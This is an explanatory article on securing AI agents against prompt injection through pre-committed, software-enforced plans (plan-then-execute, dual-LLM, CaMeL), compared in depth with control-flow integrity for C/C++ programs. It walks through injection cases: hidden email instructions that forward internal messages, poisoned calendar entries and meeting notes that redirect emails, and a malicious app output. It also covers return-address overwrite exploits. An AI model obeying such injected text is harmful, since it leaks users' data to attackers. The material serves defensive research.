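# Pre-committed plans and enforced control flow for AI agents

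## Agents, plans and control flow

An AI agent is a language model and surrounding software that together carry out a task by calling tools. Tools are outside functions that do things like read a calendar, send an email, search the web or run a command. Most agents choose each tool call only after seeing the result of the previous one. This makes them flexible, but it also gives anyone who can write something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, a chance to influence what the agent does next. In one family of defences, a model first writes a plan from the user's request alone, and ordinary software then carries out that plan and refuses any step outside it. Researchers compare this approach with control-flow integrity (CFI), an older defence that keeps a running program on the paths its code allows.

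### The agent loop and prompt injection

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the usual design works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats, potentially hundreds of times for one user request, until the model produces a final message.

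Each new prompt contains the whole of the previous one. Codex does this deliberately so that it can reuse earlier computation. As a result, a sentence from a web page opened at the third step is still part of the model's input at the thirtieth, unless the software has replaced the history with a summary. The page's text is also in the same stream of input as the user's request. Codex gives each message in that stream a role (system, developer, user or assistant), but the role only indicates how much weight the message should have. The model still computes its next tool call from everything in the prompt.

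Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker hides instructions in untrusted content, meaning text or images that the attacker could have written, and the model may follow them as if the user had given them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email containing hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages to a certain address. When the user asks the agent to summarize the inbox, the agent reads the email and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. The attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, because the same email can be sent to a thousand inboxes.

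The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field that should hold only data. Programmers largely solved that problem with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the contents of a field as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent. A database engine handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. The article therefore recommends assuming that an attacker can confuse the model, and focusing on deterministic safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

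Training has narrowed the gap considerably since then. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 was 2.0% after fifteen attempts in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, and it was zero across 129 browser scenarios. However, these rates are for particular collections of attacks. Gray Swan's attacks came from contests, and Anthropic notes that the models targeted in those contests typically do worse on them because contestants often tailored the attacks to those models. A low rate is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the next attack will fail. Plan-first designs aim to make certain actions impossible even when an injection fools the model.

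### Two calls and a blank

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) illustrates that claim with a small task. An assistant has read and write access to a user's email and calendar, and the user asks it to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". Outsiders can send the user calendar invitations, so the calendar is untrusted content.

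In the usual loop, the model first requests the calendar. It chooses its second call only after the entries, including the attacker's, have been added to the prompt. An injected entry might therefore get the model to send the schedule to a stranger, search the inbox for something more valuable, or delete messages.

In the plan-first version the assistant commits to two calls before it opens the calendar:

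```
calendar.read(today)
email.write(____, "john.doe@company.com")
```

The blank is the body of the email, which depends on the calendar entries. Software runs the first call, passes the entries to a model that formats them as text, puts the text into the blank, runs the second call and stops. If an injected entry takes over the formatting model completely and makes it output a demand to delete the inbox, the demand becomes a sentence in an email to John Doe. The formatted text does not determine the software's next step, so the entry cannot add a call. The entry also cannot change the recipient, because the address is already in the plan.

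It can still rewrite the body however the attacker likes. This gives the attacker real power, because the message goes out from the user's own account to someone who trusts it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list several goals for attackers on such an assistant, including sending an email that asks a coworker to approve a security-sensitive action or ignore an alert.

The recipient is safe here only because the planner could write the address down in advance. In another request from the same paper, the user asks the assistant to notify "my regular collaborators" of a vacation. The assistant has to identify them from past meetings and emails, so the plan can contain only a placeholder for the addresses, which will come from material that outsiders helped to write. The protection also begins only after planning. If the user unwittingly pastes an attacker's text into the request, the planner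 reads it and may produce a bad plan.

### Control flow and data flow

Control flow is which steps run, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow is which values pass from one step to another, including into the arguments of tool calls. In the schedule task, the control flow is to read the calendar once and then send one email, and the data flow is from the calendar entries into the email's body. The plan fixes the control flow but not that data flow.

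Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), who study agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, define the two matching security properties. An agent has control-flow integrity if the planner alone fixes which function calls run, their order and the conditional logic between them. It has data-flow security if untrusted data cannot manipulate the arguments of those calls or the values that decide a condition. Protecting the values that decide a condition matters once plans have branches. Suppose the schedule plan had an extra line that made the assistant send nothing on a day without meetings. An attacker could then use a false calendar entry to determine whether the email goes out. Under these definitions, the control flow would still be intact, because the planner wrote every step taken.

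Definitions of control-flow and data-flow integrity vary. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) defines control-flow integrity as the condition that every action executed belongs to the plan derived from the user's trusted request. Read literally, this is weaker, since a planned email sent twice or too early would still belong to the plan. The paper also defines data-flow integrity differently, requiring that where execution depends on untrusted data, the outcome stay within what the user authorised. This suits the schedule task, because calendar text is supposed to reach the email and a rule against all influence from the calendar would forbid the task itself. But it is much harder to check. Software can compare a proposed call with a list of planned calls, but there is no comparable list of email bodies the user would accept.

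### Stated, followed and enforced plans

Agents produced plans long before anyone used them for security, and the word now covers arrangements that offer very different amounts of protection.

A plan is often just something the model states. Codex has a built-in tool named update_plan, which, according to Vaughan (2026) in *The update_plan Tool Goes Opt-In*, is meant to give the model a structured way to record what it has done and what remains during a long task. A change merged on 31 August 2026 turned the tool off by default. According to a code comment in Docs.rs' *plan_tool.rs*, one published version of such a tool, the function does nothing useful in itself, and its value is in the record that other software can display. An agent with this tool can show the user a list of steps and then do something else.

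In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents follow their own plans. They had three open-weight models write a plan for each task, then gave the plan to an ordinary agent loop as part of its prompt. A rule-based checker looked for the declared steps in the record of the run. The share of runs that completed the steps in order ranged from 12%, for Gemma-4-26B on the bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified, to 68%, for DeepSeek-V4 on the web tasks of WebArena. Agents followed longer plans less often. On Mind2Web, another set of web tasks, DeepSeek-V4 followed 73% of its shortest plans and 6% of those with more than ten steps. For security purposes, these figures overstate how well agents keep to their plans, because the checker allowed extra actions between the declared steps, and the aim of an injection is to cause an extra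 action.

A developer can go further and tell the model to follow a plan, or train it to. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program-repair agent, most of them under some version of a plan with four phases: navigate to the bug, reproduce it, patch it, validate the patch. They scored compliance as

PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

where PPC is the fraction of the plan's phases that appear in the run, POC is the fraction whose first appearances come in the right order, and PPF falls below 1 when the run contains kinds of activity outside the plan. An agent that went straight from navigation to patching and then submitted its work had covered two phases of four, for a PPC of 0.5. One that started on reproduction before navigating scored 3/4 on order.

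The four models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small kept the phases in order but did a notable amount of work outside them. DeepSeek-V3 rarely worked outside the plan's phases, with a PPF of 0.99, but often omitted some or took them out of order. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction phase. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced the violations. On a harder benchmark, compliance dropped by 13% on average. None of these runs involved an attacker. Stronger models are now available and may well follow instructions more closely, but such a plan would still be "advisory", as Liu and colleagues describe it.

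Training a model to follow plans does not enforce them. *PilotRL* (2025), a reinforcement-learning method for agents, uses a judging prompt to rate from 0 to 2 how closely an agent's actions follow a global plan, and a run with minor deviations still earns a point. A model trained this way should follow plans more reliably, but if it makes an unplanned tool call, the call still runs.

Enforcement means that something other than the model controls whether a proposed call is executed. Software can check calls against the plan, which *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) defines as an ordered sequence of execution steps or, more generally, a directed graph of them. An interpreter may run the steps itself, so that no model can add one, or a monitor may examine each call and deny those that do not fit the plan.

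When a plan is fixed matters as much as whether it is enforced. Oota and colleagues also built executors that enforce a plan's structure in software, and these raised task success on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, from 0.48 to 0.92. Enforcement can therefore be useful even without an attacker. One of the executors revises the remaining steps after each observation, which is sensible for completing the task but could let untrusted content influence the plan. The defences that *SPA* (2026) groups together as "plan-first" instead commit to the control flow before the agent sees any untrusted tool output. Only a plan that is both enforced and fixed this early gives the guarantee in the schedule example.

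### The comparison with control-flow integrity

Martín Abadi, Mihai Budiu, Úlfar Erlingsson and Jay Ligatti described control-flow integrity in a 2005 paper cited by *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026). This defence checks each computed jump, call or return in a program against a set of permitted targets, so an attacker who has corrupted the program's memory cannot send execution wherever they like. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the plan-first pattern as a form of the same protection. The plan takes the place of the control-flow graph (the map of permitted transfers between pieces of code), tool calls take the place of jumps, and the interpreter or monitor does the checking. The comparison is limited because a program's graph comes from existing code, whereas a model writes a new plan for each request, and the software will enforce that plan even if it is a poor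 one.

Plans vary in how much they fix in advance. The loosest commit only to a set of tools and disable the rest, while strict ones fix every call, the order of the calls and most of their arguments. An attacker may still be able to exploit the permitted calls and the arguments left blank, such as the body of the email to John Doe. A plan can also make the agent less useful. An agent that answers questions from a database normally looks at the first result and queries again if it is not enough. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that cutting the link between the results and the model protects the agent from whatever is in the database, but also takes away its ability to judge whether it has found the answer.

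## How control-flow integrity works in programs, and how precise it can be

Programs need this defence because C and C++, the languages of much operating-system and browser code, let a program overwrite parts of its own memory by mistake. When a program calls a function, it stores the address at which to resume once the function finishes. This return address sits on the stack, an area of memory that also holds the function's local variables. If the function copies input into one of those variables without checking the length, an input that is too long overwrites the memory next to the variable. *A survey of Hardware-based Control Flow Integrity (CFI)* (De Clercq and Verbauwhede, 2017) describes how attackers use this bug to replace the return address, so that the processor continues from an address they chose when the function ends. Attackers can replace a function pointer in the same way,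 a function pointer being a variable that holds the address of a function the program will call later.

Early attackers put their own machine code in the oversized input and sent the processor to it. Modern systems prevent this by making each region of memory either writable or executable, but not both. Attackers then turned to code already in the program. For example, most C programs include the standard C library, so an attacker could redirect a return to a library function that can open a command shell. Prompt injection is similar because the attacker adds no new tool to the agent, but tries to get the agent to make a call it can already make.

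### Checking each computed transfer

*Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005) proposes requiring a program's execution to follow a control-flow graph fixed ahead of time. It assumes an attacker who can rewrite all of the program's data memory at any moment. Control-flow integrity (CFI) therefore limits where execution can go after an overflow, but doesn't prevent the overflow itself.

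The first step is to build the graph, which Abadi and colleagues did by analysing the program's machine code. Most jumps and calls have a fixed destination written into the code, so an attacker who cannot modify the code cannot change the destination. The remaining transfers, mainly calls through pointers, jumps through tables and returns, are computed, meaning that the program looks up the destination while it runs.

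A rewriting tool then groups the possible destinations into classes. Two destinations share a class if the graph has edges to both from the same set of sources. The tool writes a numeric ID at every destination and inserts a short check before every computed transfer. At run time, the check compares the ID at the actual destination with the ID of the class that the transfer may reach. If they differ, the program aborts.

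Abadi and colleagues illustrate this with a function that sorts two lists by calling a general sorting routine twice:

```
sort2(a, b, len):
    sort(a, len, lt)
    sort(b, len, gt)
```

Here `lt` and `gt` are functions that compare two numbers, and `sort` receives a pointer to one of them. Both begin with the ID 17, and `sort` makes the call only if it finds a 17 at the destination. Both return to the point just after that call, which has the ID 23. When `sort` finishes, it checks for the ID 55, which the tool has placed after each of the two calls in `sort2`. An attacker who overwrites the pointer can make `sort` use `gt` instead of `lt`, which would put the list in the wrong order, but cannot make it call a function that lacks the ID 17.

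These checks work only if no ID appears by chance elsewhere in the code, the program cannot modify its own code, and the processor does not execute data. Otherwise an attacker could overwrite a check, or put the correct ID in front of their own code. The few registers (storage slots inside the processor) that the checks use must also be safe from tampering.

Under these assumptions, Abadi and colleagues proved that CFI holds on a simplified machine. The machine can take a normal step, in which it executes an instruction, or an attack step, in which the attacker changes the data memory and most registers arbitrarily. Suppose a correctly instrumented program starts at its first instruction and passes through the states S₀, S₁, …, Sₙ. Writing pc(S) for the address of the next instruction in state S, the theorem is that for every i from 0 to n − 1:

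either Sᵢ → Sᵢ₊₁ is an attack step, or pc(Sᵢ₊₁) is one of the successors that the graph allows for pc(Sᵢ).

An attack step does not change the program counter, so the program stays within the graph whatever the attacker writes to memory. The proof is a long but standard induction on execution steps. It covers a simplified machine without virtual memory, dynamic linking or threads. Abadi and colleagues did not attempt a similar proof for the x86 processors on which their implementation ran. The theorem also takes the graph as given, so it holds equally for a very permissive graph and a strict one.

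They also examined several well-known exploits by hand, including the Blaster and Slammer worms. CFI would have stopped almost all of them, because each one made the program leave its control-flow graph. It would not have stopped Nimda and similar attacks, in which a program misparsed an input string, such as a web address, and then launched a command shell through its own ordinary code.

### Returns and the shadow stack

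One check in the sorting example is weaker than it should be. `sort` may return to the point after either call to `sort` in `sort2`, because both points have the ID 55. An attacker who corrupts the return address during the first call could therefore skip the second call, and the check would still pass.

CFI research distinguishes forward transfers, which are calls and jumps into new code, from backward transfers, which are returns to the caller. In *Control-Flow Integrity*, a survey comparing the main schemes, Burow, Carr and colleagues (2016) explain why returns are a problem for any fixed graph. If two functions call the same third function, the third must be able to return to either, but the correct destination depends on which one called it this time. Even a perfect analysis done in advance can only list all the callers, and a commonly used function may have many.

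A shadow stack solves this by keeping a second copy of return addresses in protected memory. Each call saves its return address there, and each return either compares the address on the ordinary stack with the protected copy or, as in the version by Abadi and colleagues, simply uses the copy. Every return then has exactly one permitted destination. This removes much of the freedom an attacker needs for return-oriented programming, which chains together fragments of a program's own code. The shadow stack must be protected from the attacker, and in the 2005 design CFI itself helped protect it by guaranteeing that only the inserted call and return code could access that memory.

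A monitor that only checks an agent's calls against a list of planned calls has the same weakness as a return check without a shadow stack, because it keeps no record of which steps have already run.

### Why the graph is always an approximation

Forward transfers have no equivalent of the shadow stack, because no earlier event determines the one correct destination. Instead, an analysis must work out in advance which functions each pointer might refer to. Burow and colleagues give the example of a short program that reads a number. If the number is not zero, the program sets a pointer to the function `foo` and calls it. Otherwise, it sets the pointer to `bar` and calls that. A reader can tell which function each call will reach, but an analysis that ignores the order of statements, or that groups functions by type, will put `foo` and `bar` in the same class and permit both at each call.

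A flow-sensitive analysis, which takes the order of statements into account, handles this example correctly. But Burow and colleagues point out that every known technique over-approximates to some extent. The analysis has to cover every value that a pointer could take on any input, and no algorithm can determine this exactly for all programs. It also has to err on the permissive side, because the program will crash in normal use if the graph lacks a necessary edge. An attacker may be able to use the unnecessary edges that this leaves in the graph.

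A study by Mock and others, cited by Burow and colleagues, compared three simple pointer analyses with what pointers did when the programs ran. The analyses found a single possible target for 14% of pointers, but 97% had a single target in the runs. Other inputs might have led to other targets, so the 97% figure overstates how precise a control-flow graph could be. Better analyses also now work on large programs. Still, the difference suggests that most of the targets such graphs allow are never used.

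Practical schemes often use types instead of detailed pointer analysis. The scheme in LLVM, the compiler project that includes the C and C++ compiler Clang, lets a call through a pointer reach any function with the expected type. *A Practical Guideline and Taxonomy to LLVM's Control Flow Integrity* (Houy, Kreyssig and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that takes an integer and returns a generic pointer. Any other function in the program with that type is also a valid target, and for common types there may be many.

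IDs can make a policy looser than the control-flow graph it is based on. Suppose the graph allows one call to reach only the function m, and another to reach either m or m′. If m and m′ share an ID, the check also lets the first call reach m′. Abadi and colleagues suggest giving some destinations more than one ID, or making separate copies of a function for different callers. In practice, accepting the extra edge is often simpler.

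An agent's plan can be much narrower than a program's control-flow graph, because the plan does not have to allow for every possible input. But a planner can leave out a step that the task needs, whereas a sound program analysis errs only by permitting too much.

### Coarse, fine, context-sensitive and per-input policies

De Clercq and Verbauwhede call a policy fine-grained if it allows only transfers along valid edges of the control-flow graph. A coarse-grained policy enforces simple rules, such as requiring a return to go to a point just after some call and a computed call to go to the start of some function. Researchers use these terms inconsistently, and Burow and colleagues would prefer to replace them with a description of the analysis behind each policy.

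Coarse policies add little overhead and prevent some attacks. Abadi and colleagues wrote working exploits for a short function that computes a median, and these relied on jumping into the middle of an existing function. Even a graph that permits calls to the start of every function blocks such jumps. But later attacks defeated coarse policies that had only one to three classes of targets, because such large classes still let attackers jump to plenty of useful code.

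Context-sensitive policies are more precise because they depend on how execution reached a transfer. Suppose a helper function returns whatever object it is given, and one part of the program passes it an object of type A while another passes it one of type B. An analysis without context would treat both types as possible results for either caller. Analyzing the two calls separately gives the right type for each. PathArmor applies this idea while the program runs. An Intel processor feature records the 16 most recent computed transfers, and PathArmor checks this path before the program makes a request to the operating system.

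Burow and colleagues rate the ideal version of PathArmor as highly precise for both calls and returns, but the short record limits its precision in practice. PathArmor also trusts the libraries that a program loads, and it checks less often than a scheme that guards every computed transfer. Its developers reported a mean slowdown of 3%.

Per-input CFI adapts the control-flow graph to the current run. Its main example, πCFI, starts with a graph from static analysis but activates edges only as the run needs them, so a target needed only for other inputs can stay closed. Burow and colleagues considered this the most precise scheme available in 2016. The advantage may shrink during a long run, because active edges accumulate and the policy moves closer to the full graph. πCFI is probably the CFI scheme most similar to a plan written for one request, but unlike a model that revises its plan, it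 can only activate edges already in the original graph.

### Measuring precision

Researchers have often reported the precision of CFI as the average reduction in targets, known as AIR. If a program has n computed transfers and S possible targets in total, and the policy leaves the set Tᵢ available to the i-th transfer, then

AIR = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |Tᵢ| / S

Nearly all schemes score above 99%, but even a score that high can leave enough targets for an attack. If a program has 10,000 possible targets and a policy removes 99% of them at every transfer, 100 remain, and an attacker may need only one. Burow and colleagues make the same point about the standard C library on a 2014 version of Ubuntu. The library contains about 1.8 MB of executable code, so an AIR of 99.9% would leave 1,841 targets, which is probably enough for an arbitrary attack.

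An average can also hide one very weak point. Suppose the invented program has 100 computed calls. Policy A gives each call its own class of 100 targets. Policy B gives 99 of the calls a single target each and the last call the other 9,901. Both policies average 100 targets per call, so both have an AIR of 99%, but under policy B an attacker who controls the last call can send it almost anywhere.

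Burow and colleagues propose a different measure, the number of target classes divided by the size of the largest class. Higher values are better. Policy A scores 100/100 = 1, while policy B scores 100/9,901, or about 0.01. This measure is an improvement, but it doesn't account for whether a class contains dangerous functions, such as one that changes memory permissions, or whether an attacker can reach the calls that use that class. A scheme can also score lower for closing off classes that a run doesn't need.

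They compiled a set of standard benchmark programs under several schemes and counted the resulting classes for forward transfers. The results for one of these programs, an interpreter for the Perl language, show how much depends on the rule for grouping functions:

| Scheme | How it groups permitted targets | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| IFCC, single mode | All functions together | 1 |
| Lockdown | By library | 4 |
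| IFCC, arity mode | By number of arguments | 6 |
| IFCC, simplified mode | By number and rough kind of arguments | 12 |
| πCFI | By type, activated during the run | 30 |
| LLVM-CFI 3.9 | By type | 36 |
| MCFI, the predecessor of πCFI | By type | 38 |
| IFCC, full mode | By exact argument and return types | 40 |
| Observed in a run | By the targets that each call really used | 83 |

IFCC was an earlier LLVM scheme that LLVM-CFI has since replaced. The last row gives a lower bound on the number of classes a perfectly precise policy would need, because a single run does not exercise every call. Even so, it has about twice as many classes as the most precise enforced policy.

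Class sizes are harder to interpret. Across the benchmarks, the typical class was smaller under MCFI than under IFCC, but MCFI's largest classes were at least as big as IFCC's. LLVM-CFI 3.9 had fewer very large classes than MCFI but a higher median class size. Burow and colleagues leave open which of these is safer in practice. They suggest that the best test would be to have skilled people attack each protected program, but this would be slow and difficult to standardise.

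### Run-time overhead

The first implementation by Abadi and colleagues slowed the benchmark programs by 16% on average, with a range of 0% to 45%, and made the program files about 8% larger. With the shadow stack, the average slowdown was 21%. According to work that Burow and colleagues cite, defences that slow programs by more than 10% rarely see wide use, and companies prefer less than 5%.

Later schemes mostly meet that target. Burow and colleagues measured the following mean slowdowns, each relative to the same compiler without CFI:

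| Scheme | What it protects | Mean slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| LLVM-CFI 3.7 | C++ virtual calls | 1.1% |
| VTI | C++ virtual calls | 1.3% |
| Microsoft's Control Flow Guard | Computed calls | 2.3% |
| πCFI | Computed calls and returns | 4.0% |
| LLVM-CFI 3.9 | Virtual calls and other computed calls | 4.4% |
| VTV, in the GCC compiler | C++ virtual calls | 4.6% |

In a virtual call, the program looks up the right version of a C++ method in a table. The figures are only roughly comparable, because not every scheme could run every benchmark and schemes limited to virtual calls were tested only on C++ programs. The slowdown depends heavily on how often a program makes computed calls. On one C++ benchmark with many such calls, LLVM-CFI 3.9 slowed the program by 7.2%. πCFI's more precise setting for returns turns off a compiler optimisation and raises its mean slowdown to 5.8%.

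Shadow stacks slow programs further unless the processor supports them. Burow and colleagues cite average slowdowns of 3% to 14% for software shadow stacks. Research designs with special hardware protected both calls and returns with a slowdown of about 2%.

### Deployment and compatibility

Speed is therefore no longer the main obstacle to using CFI. Houy and colleagues say Android and Windows have integrated it successfully, while adoption on Linux remains uneven. Android and Chromium, the browser project behind Chrome, both use versions of LLVM's scheme, and Google has shipped Android with a CFI-protected kernel since 2018. LLVM offers seven checks for C and C++ programs, which developers can turn on individually. Four check kinds of call, and three check casts, which treat an object as having a different type.

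Microsoft's Control Flow Guard uses a much looser rule. Before a computed call, the program checks a map of valid function entry points, and the call may go to any of them, whatever the function's type. Intel's Control-flow Enforcement Technology has a hardware shadow stack that lets a function return only to the place that called it, but a computed call or jump may go to any place in the program that begins with a special marker instruction. In the terms used by Burow and colleagues, all forward transfers share a single class.

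Houy and colleagues tested LLVM's stricter checks against real attacks by compiling four vulnerable programs with each of the seven variants and running public exploits against them. The check on calls through function pointers blocked the two exploits that corrupted a function pointer, one against `sudo`, the Unix command for running programs as an administrator, and one against the speech synthesiser eSpeak NG. The other two exploits succeeded. One crashed the media tool Bento4 by using memory the program had already released, without causing an invalid call. The other exploited a mistaken assumption about an object's type in an XML library, where there was no cast for LLVM to check. Four cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and a different exploit for `sudo` might still get past CFI.

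The bigger problem for developers is that a strict policy can crash a program that is working correctly. *CFIghter* (Houy, Kreyssig and Bartel, 2025) identifies several causes. LLVM needs all of a program's code at build time, but many programs load shared libraries or plugins later. Older C code also often calls a function through a pointer of a slightly different type. Such a call may work correctly, but LLVM's check can't distinguish it from an attack.

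The tool CFIghter finds these false alarms by running a project's own tests, then looks for the smallest exemption that stops each crash. It first exempts a single function. If that isn't enough, it widens the exemption to the function's callers and eventually to a whole source file. CFIghter found no false alarms in three collections of standard GNU utilities. In a fourth project, util-linux, strict CFI caused false alarms in 48 of 234 tests, and CFIghter fixed 46 of them. Most came from two source files that many of the tests relied on.

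These fixes make the policy looser. The paper's results section says that 89.46% of computed transfers in util-linux remain protected, while its conclusion says 86.29%. The difference equals the 3.17% that the paper lists as ignored, so the lower figure is probably the better estimate of strict protection. A developer in a hurry could instead turn CFI off for the whole library that caused most of the problems, which would leave 84.27% protected. The tests covered only about half of the project's lines of code. Strict checks in the other half might still stop the program during legitimate use, so a cautious developer has a reason to loosen the policy further than the tests require.

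Adopting CFI can be too much work for a large browser. According to Houy and colleagues, Firefox's developers have long planned to adopt LLVM's CFI, but compatibility problems have so far prevented them. Browsers also compile JavaScript into machine code while they run, and a control-flow graph built in advance cannot include that code. Microsoft adapted its Edge browser to register new permitted targets with Control Flow Guard as it generates code. RockJIT, a research system that Burow and colleagues describe, instead applies a coarse policy to the generated code and a stricter one to the rest of the program. Its designers argue that this is acceptable as long as the generated code cannot make requests to the operating system directly.

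## How an agent's plan is written and enforced

An enforceable plan can take many forms, from a single choice on a menu to a program with branches and loops. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns that cover most of this range. A more expressive plan suits more tasks but isn't always less restrictive. For example, a full program can restrict an agent more than a list of permitted tools does.

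### One action from a fixed list

In the action-selector pattern, a developer writes a list of actions in advance, and the model only matches the user's request to one or more of them. A customer-service chatbot might be able to link to the customer's last order, or point to the settings for passwords and payment details, and do nothing else. Software runs the chosen action without showing the result to the model, so an attacker who controls the result cannot influence what the model does. If the model outputs something that isn't on the list, there is no code to carry it out. Some actions are templates, such as a database query with a blank for the order number, which the model can still fill in wrongly.

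The model reads the user's request, which may itself contain an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest context minimisation for some of these cases. Suppose a customer asks for a quote on a new car and adds text meant to make the chatbot offer a large discount. The system first has the model turn the request into a database query. It then deletes the request, including the added text, from the model's input before the model uses the query's results to write the quote.

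### A limited set of tools

Many tasks need several steps that no developer can list in advance. One simple defence is to have the model name the tools it needs before it reads anything untrusted. Software then disables all other tools, and the agent loop runs as usual. The schedule assistant would commit to `calendar.read` and `email.write`. A malicious calendar entry could no longer make it delete messages, but could still make it send the schedule to a stranger or send twenty emails.

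*IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this defence on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated workspace, Slack, travel and banking settings. Under the most effective of four kinds of attack, the defence lowered the attack success rate against GPT-4o mini, a weak model by current standards, from 27.19% to 4.93%. The rate in the banking tasks was still 11.11%, perhaps because the user's task often needs the same payment tool as the attacker's.

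IsolateGPT, a system that runs each app in isolation, also enforces only a list of apps. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) explains that IsolateGPT's planner writes a plan with an order and inputs, but the system keeps only the app names. Another model then reads each result and picks the next app. Li and colleagues showed that a malicious ride-fare app could return text that made this model report an inflated price for a competitor, in an attack that needed no app outside the list.

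### A fixed list of calls

The two-line schedule plan follows the plan-then-execute pattern, which fixes the tools and the order and number of calls. Software takes each call from the plan and tracks which steps have run, so a planned email cannot go out twice.

The pattern lets the model read tool outputs and use them to fill in later arguments, so in a long task one malicious document could affect every argument filled in after it. The map-reduce pattern limits this damage by giving each document to a separate model that has no ability to do harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it contains an invoice, and a later step collects the matching files and sends them. A malicious file can cause its model to mark it as an invoice,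 which an attacker could also achieve by submitting an actual invoice, but it cannot affect the results for other files.

The later step must not reintroduce the problem. It can be ordinary software that tolerates a few bad answers. If it is a model with tools, software must first check that each answer has a harmless form, such as a number.

### A planner and a quarantined model

Free text fails such a check, yet most useful tasks involve some. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), a blog post by the developer Simon Willison, proposes sealing the text inside variables. A privileged model, which acts as the planner, can request tool calls but never sees untrusted content. A quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools. The controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the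 design works as follows:

1. The planner asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1` and gives the planner only that name.
2. The planner asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the output as `$VAR2`.
3. The planner asks the controller to display `$VAR2`. The controller inserts the summary and shows it to the user.

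If instructions in the email take over the quarantined model, the model writes a bad summary. The controller may show the planner an answer only if the answer cannot carry instructions, for example when the controller has checked that it is one of a few fixed categories.

In this version the planner chooses its steps one at a time instead of committing to a complete plan. It is still safe from injected instructions because it receives only variable names. A later system, FIDES, also calls the planner once per action and hides tool outputs from it, according to Foerster and colleagues.

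The sealed value can still be wrong. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) discusses a case in which the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and both the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address in the notes, so an attacker who can write in them can make it return a different one. The planner will then send the document there without seeing the address.

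Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad" in 2023. It adds complexity, and a single programming mistake that shows untrusted text to the planner would undo the protection. The user still reads the quarantined model's output, so an attacker could use that output to persuade the user to copy private data into a malicious website.

### A program run by an interpreter

In the code-then-execute pattern, the planner writes a complete program before any tool runs. The main example is CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning), which a Google DeepMind paper introduced in 2025. CaMeL's planner sees only the user's instruction and descriptions of the environment, according to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents. The planner writes in a restricted form of Python, a language that models already know well, and a custom interpreter parses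 the program and runs it piece by piece.

The schedule task, in a program adapted from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, takes three lines:

```
entries = calendar.read(today)
body = quarantined_model("Format this data", entries)
email.write(body, "john.doe@company.com")
```

The planner finishes before the interpreter starts. On the first line, the interpreter calls the calendar tool and stores the result in `entries`. On the second, it gives the entries to the quarantined model, which has no tools, and stores the output in `body`. On the third, it sends `body` to the address the planner specified, and the run ends. As with the two-line plan, a malicious invitation can change the text of the email but cannot add a fourth line.

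CaMeL improves on the dual-model pattern by recording where each value came from. In the schedule program, `entries` comes from the calendar, `body` inherits that origin, and the address comes from the planner. Before a tool call, the interpreter can check these labels against a policy, such as a rule that email may go only to trusted recipients. The schedule program's address passes this check. In the request about Bob, the label shows that the address came from the meeting notes. If the user doesn't already trust that address, the system can ask them to approve the email. The interpreter can also require the quarantined model to return only text formatted as an email address. This blocks a paragraph of instructions, but an attacker's address would still pass.

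A program can branch on values the planner has never seen, and CaMeL lets untrusted data determine which branch runs. Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo tasks averaged about 52 lines, with five tool calls and four branches. Programs for operating a computer through its screen were much larger.

The planner also has to write code that handles tool results before it can see them. An ordinary agent can look at a calendar entry to see how the tool formats a start time, but CaMeL's planner cannot. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add the full return format to every tool description, as CaMeL's original evaluation had done. They call this a modest, one-time job for each set of tools.

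The split between the models has a privacy benefit. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so a small quarantined model may be enough. Willison notes that it could run on the user's own machine while a larger planner runs in the cloud. The planner's provider would then see the request but none of the user's emails or files.

CaMeL also runs its interpreter in a loop that retries failed programs. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite work by Garby and others showing that this loop can leak information, because whether a program fails can depend on the data.

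### A graph that can gain read-only steps

A CaMeL program cannot add steps after it starts. Suppose a user wants to post employees' hobbies on the company website, and one employee has sent a link instead of an answer. The program cannot open the link unless the planner included a call to do so when it wrote the program.

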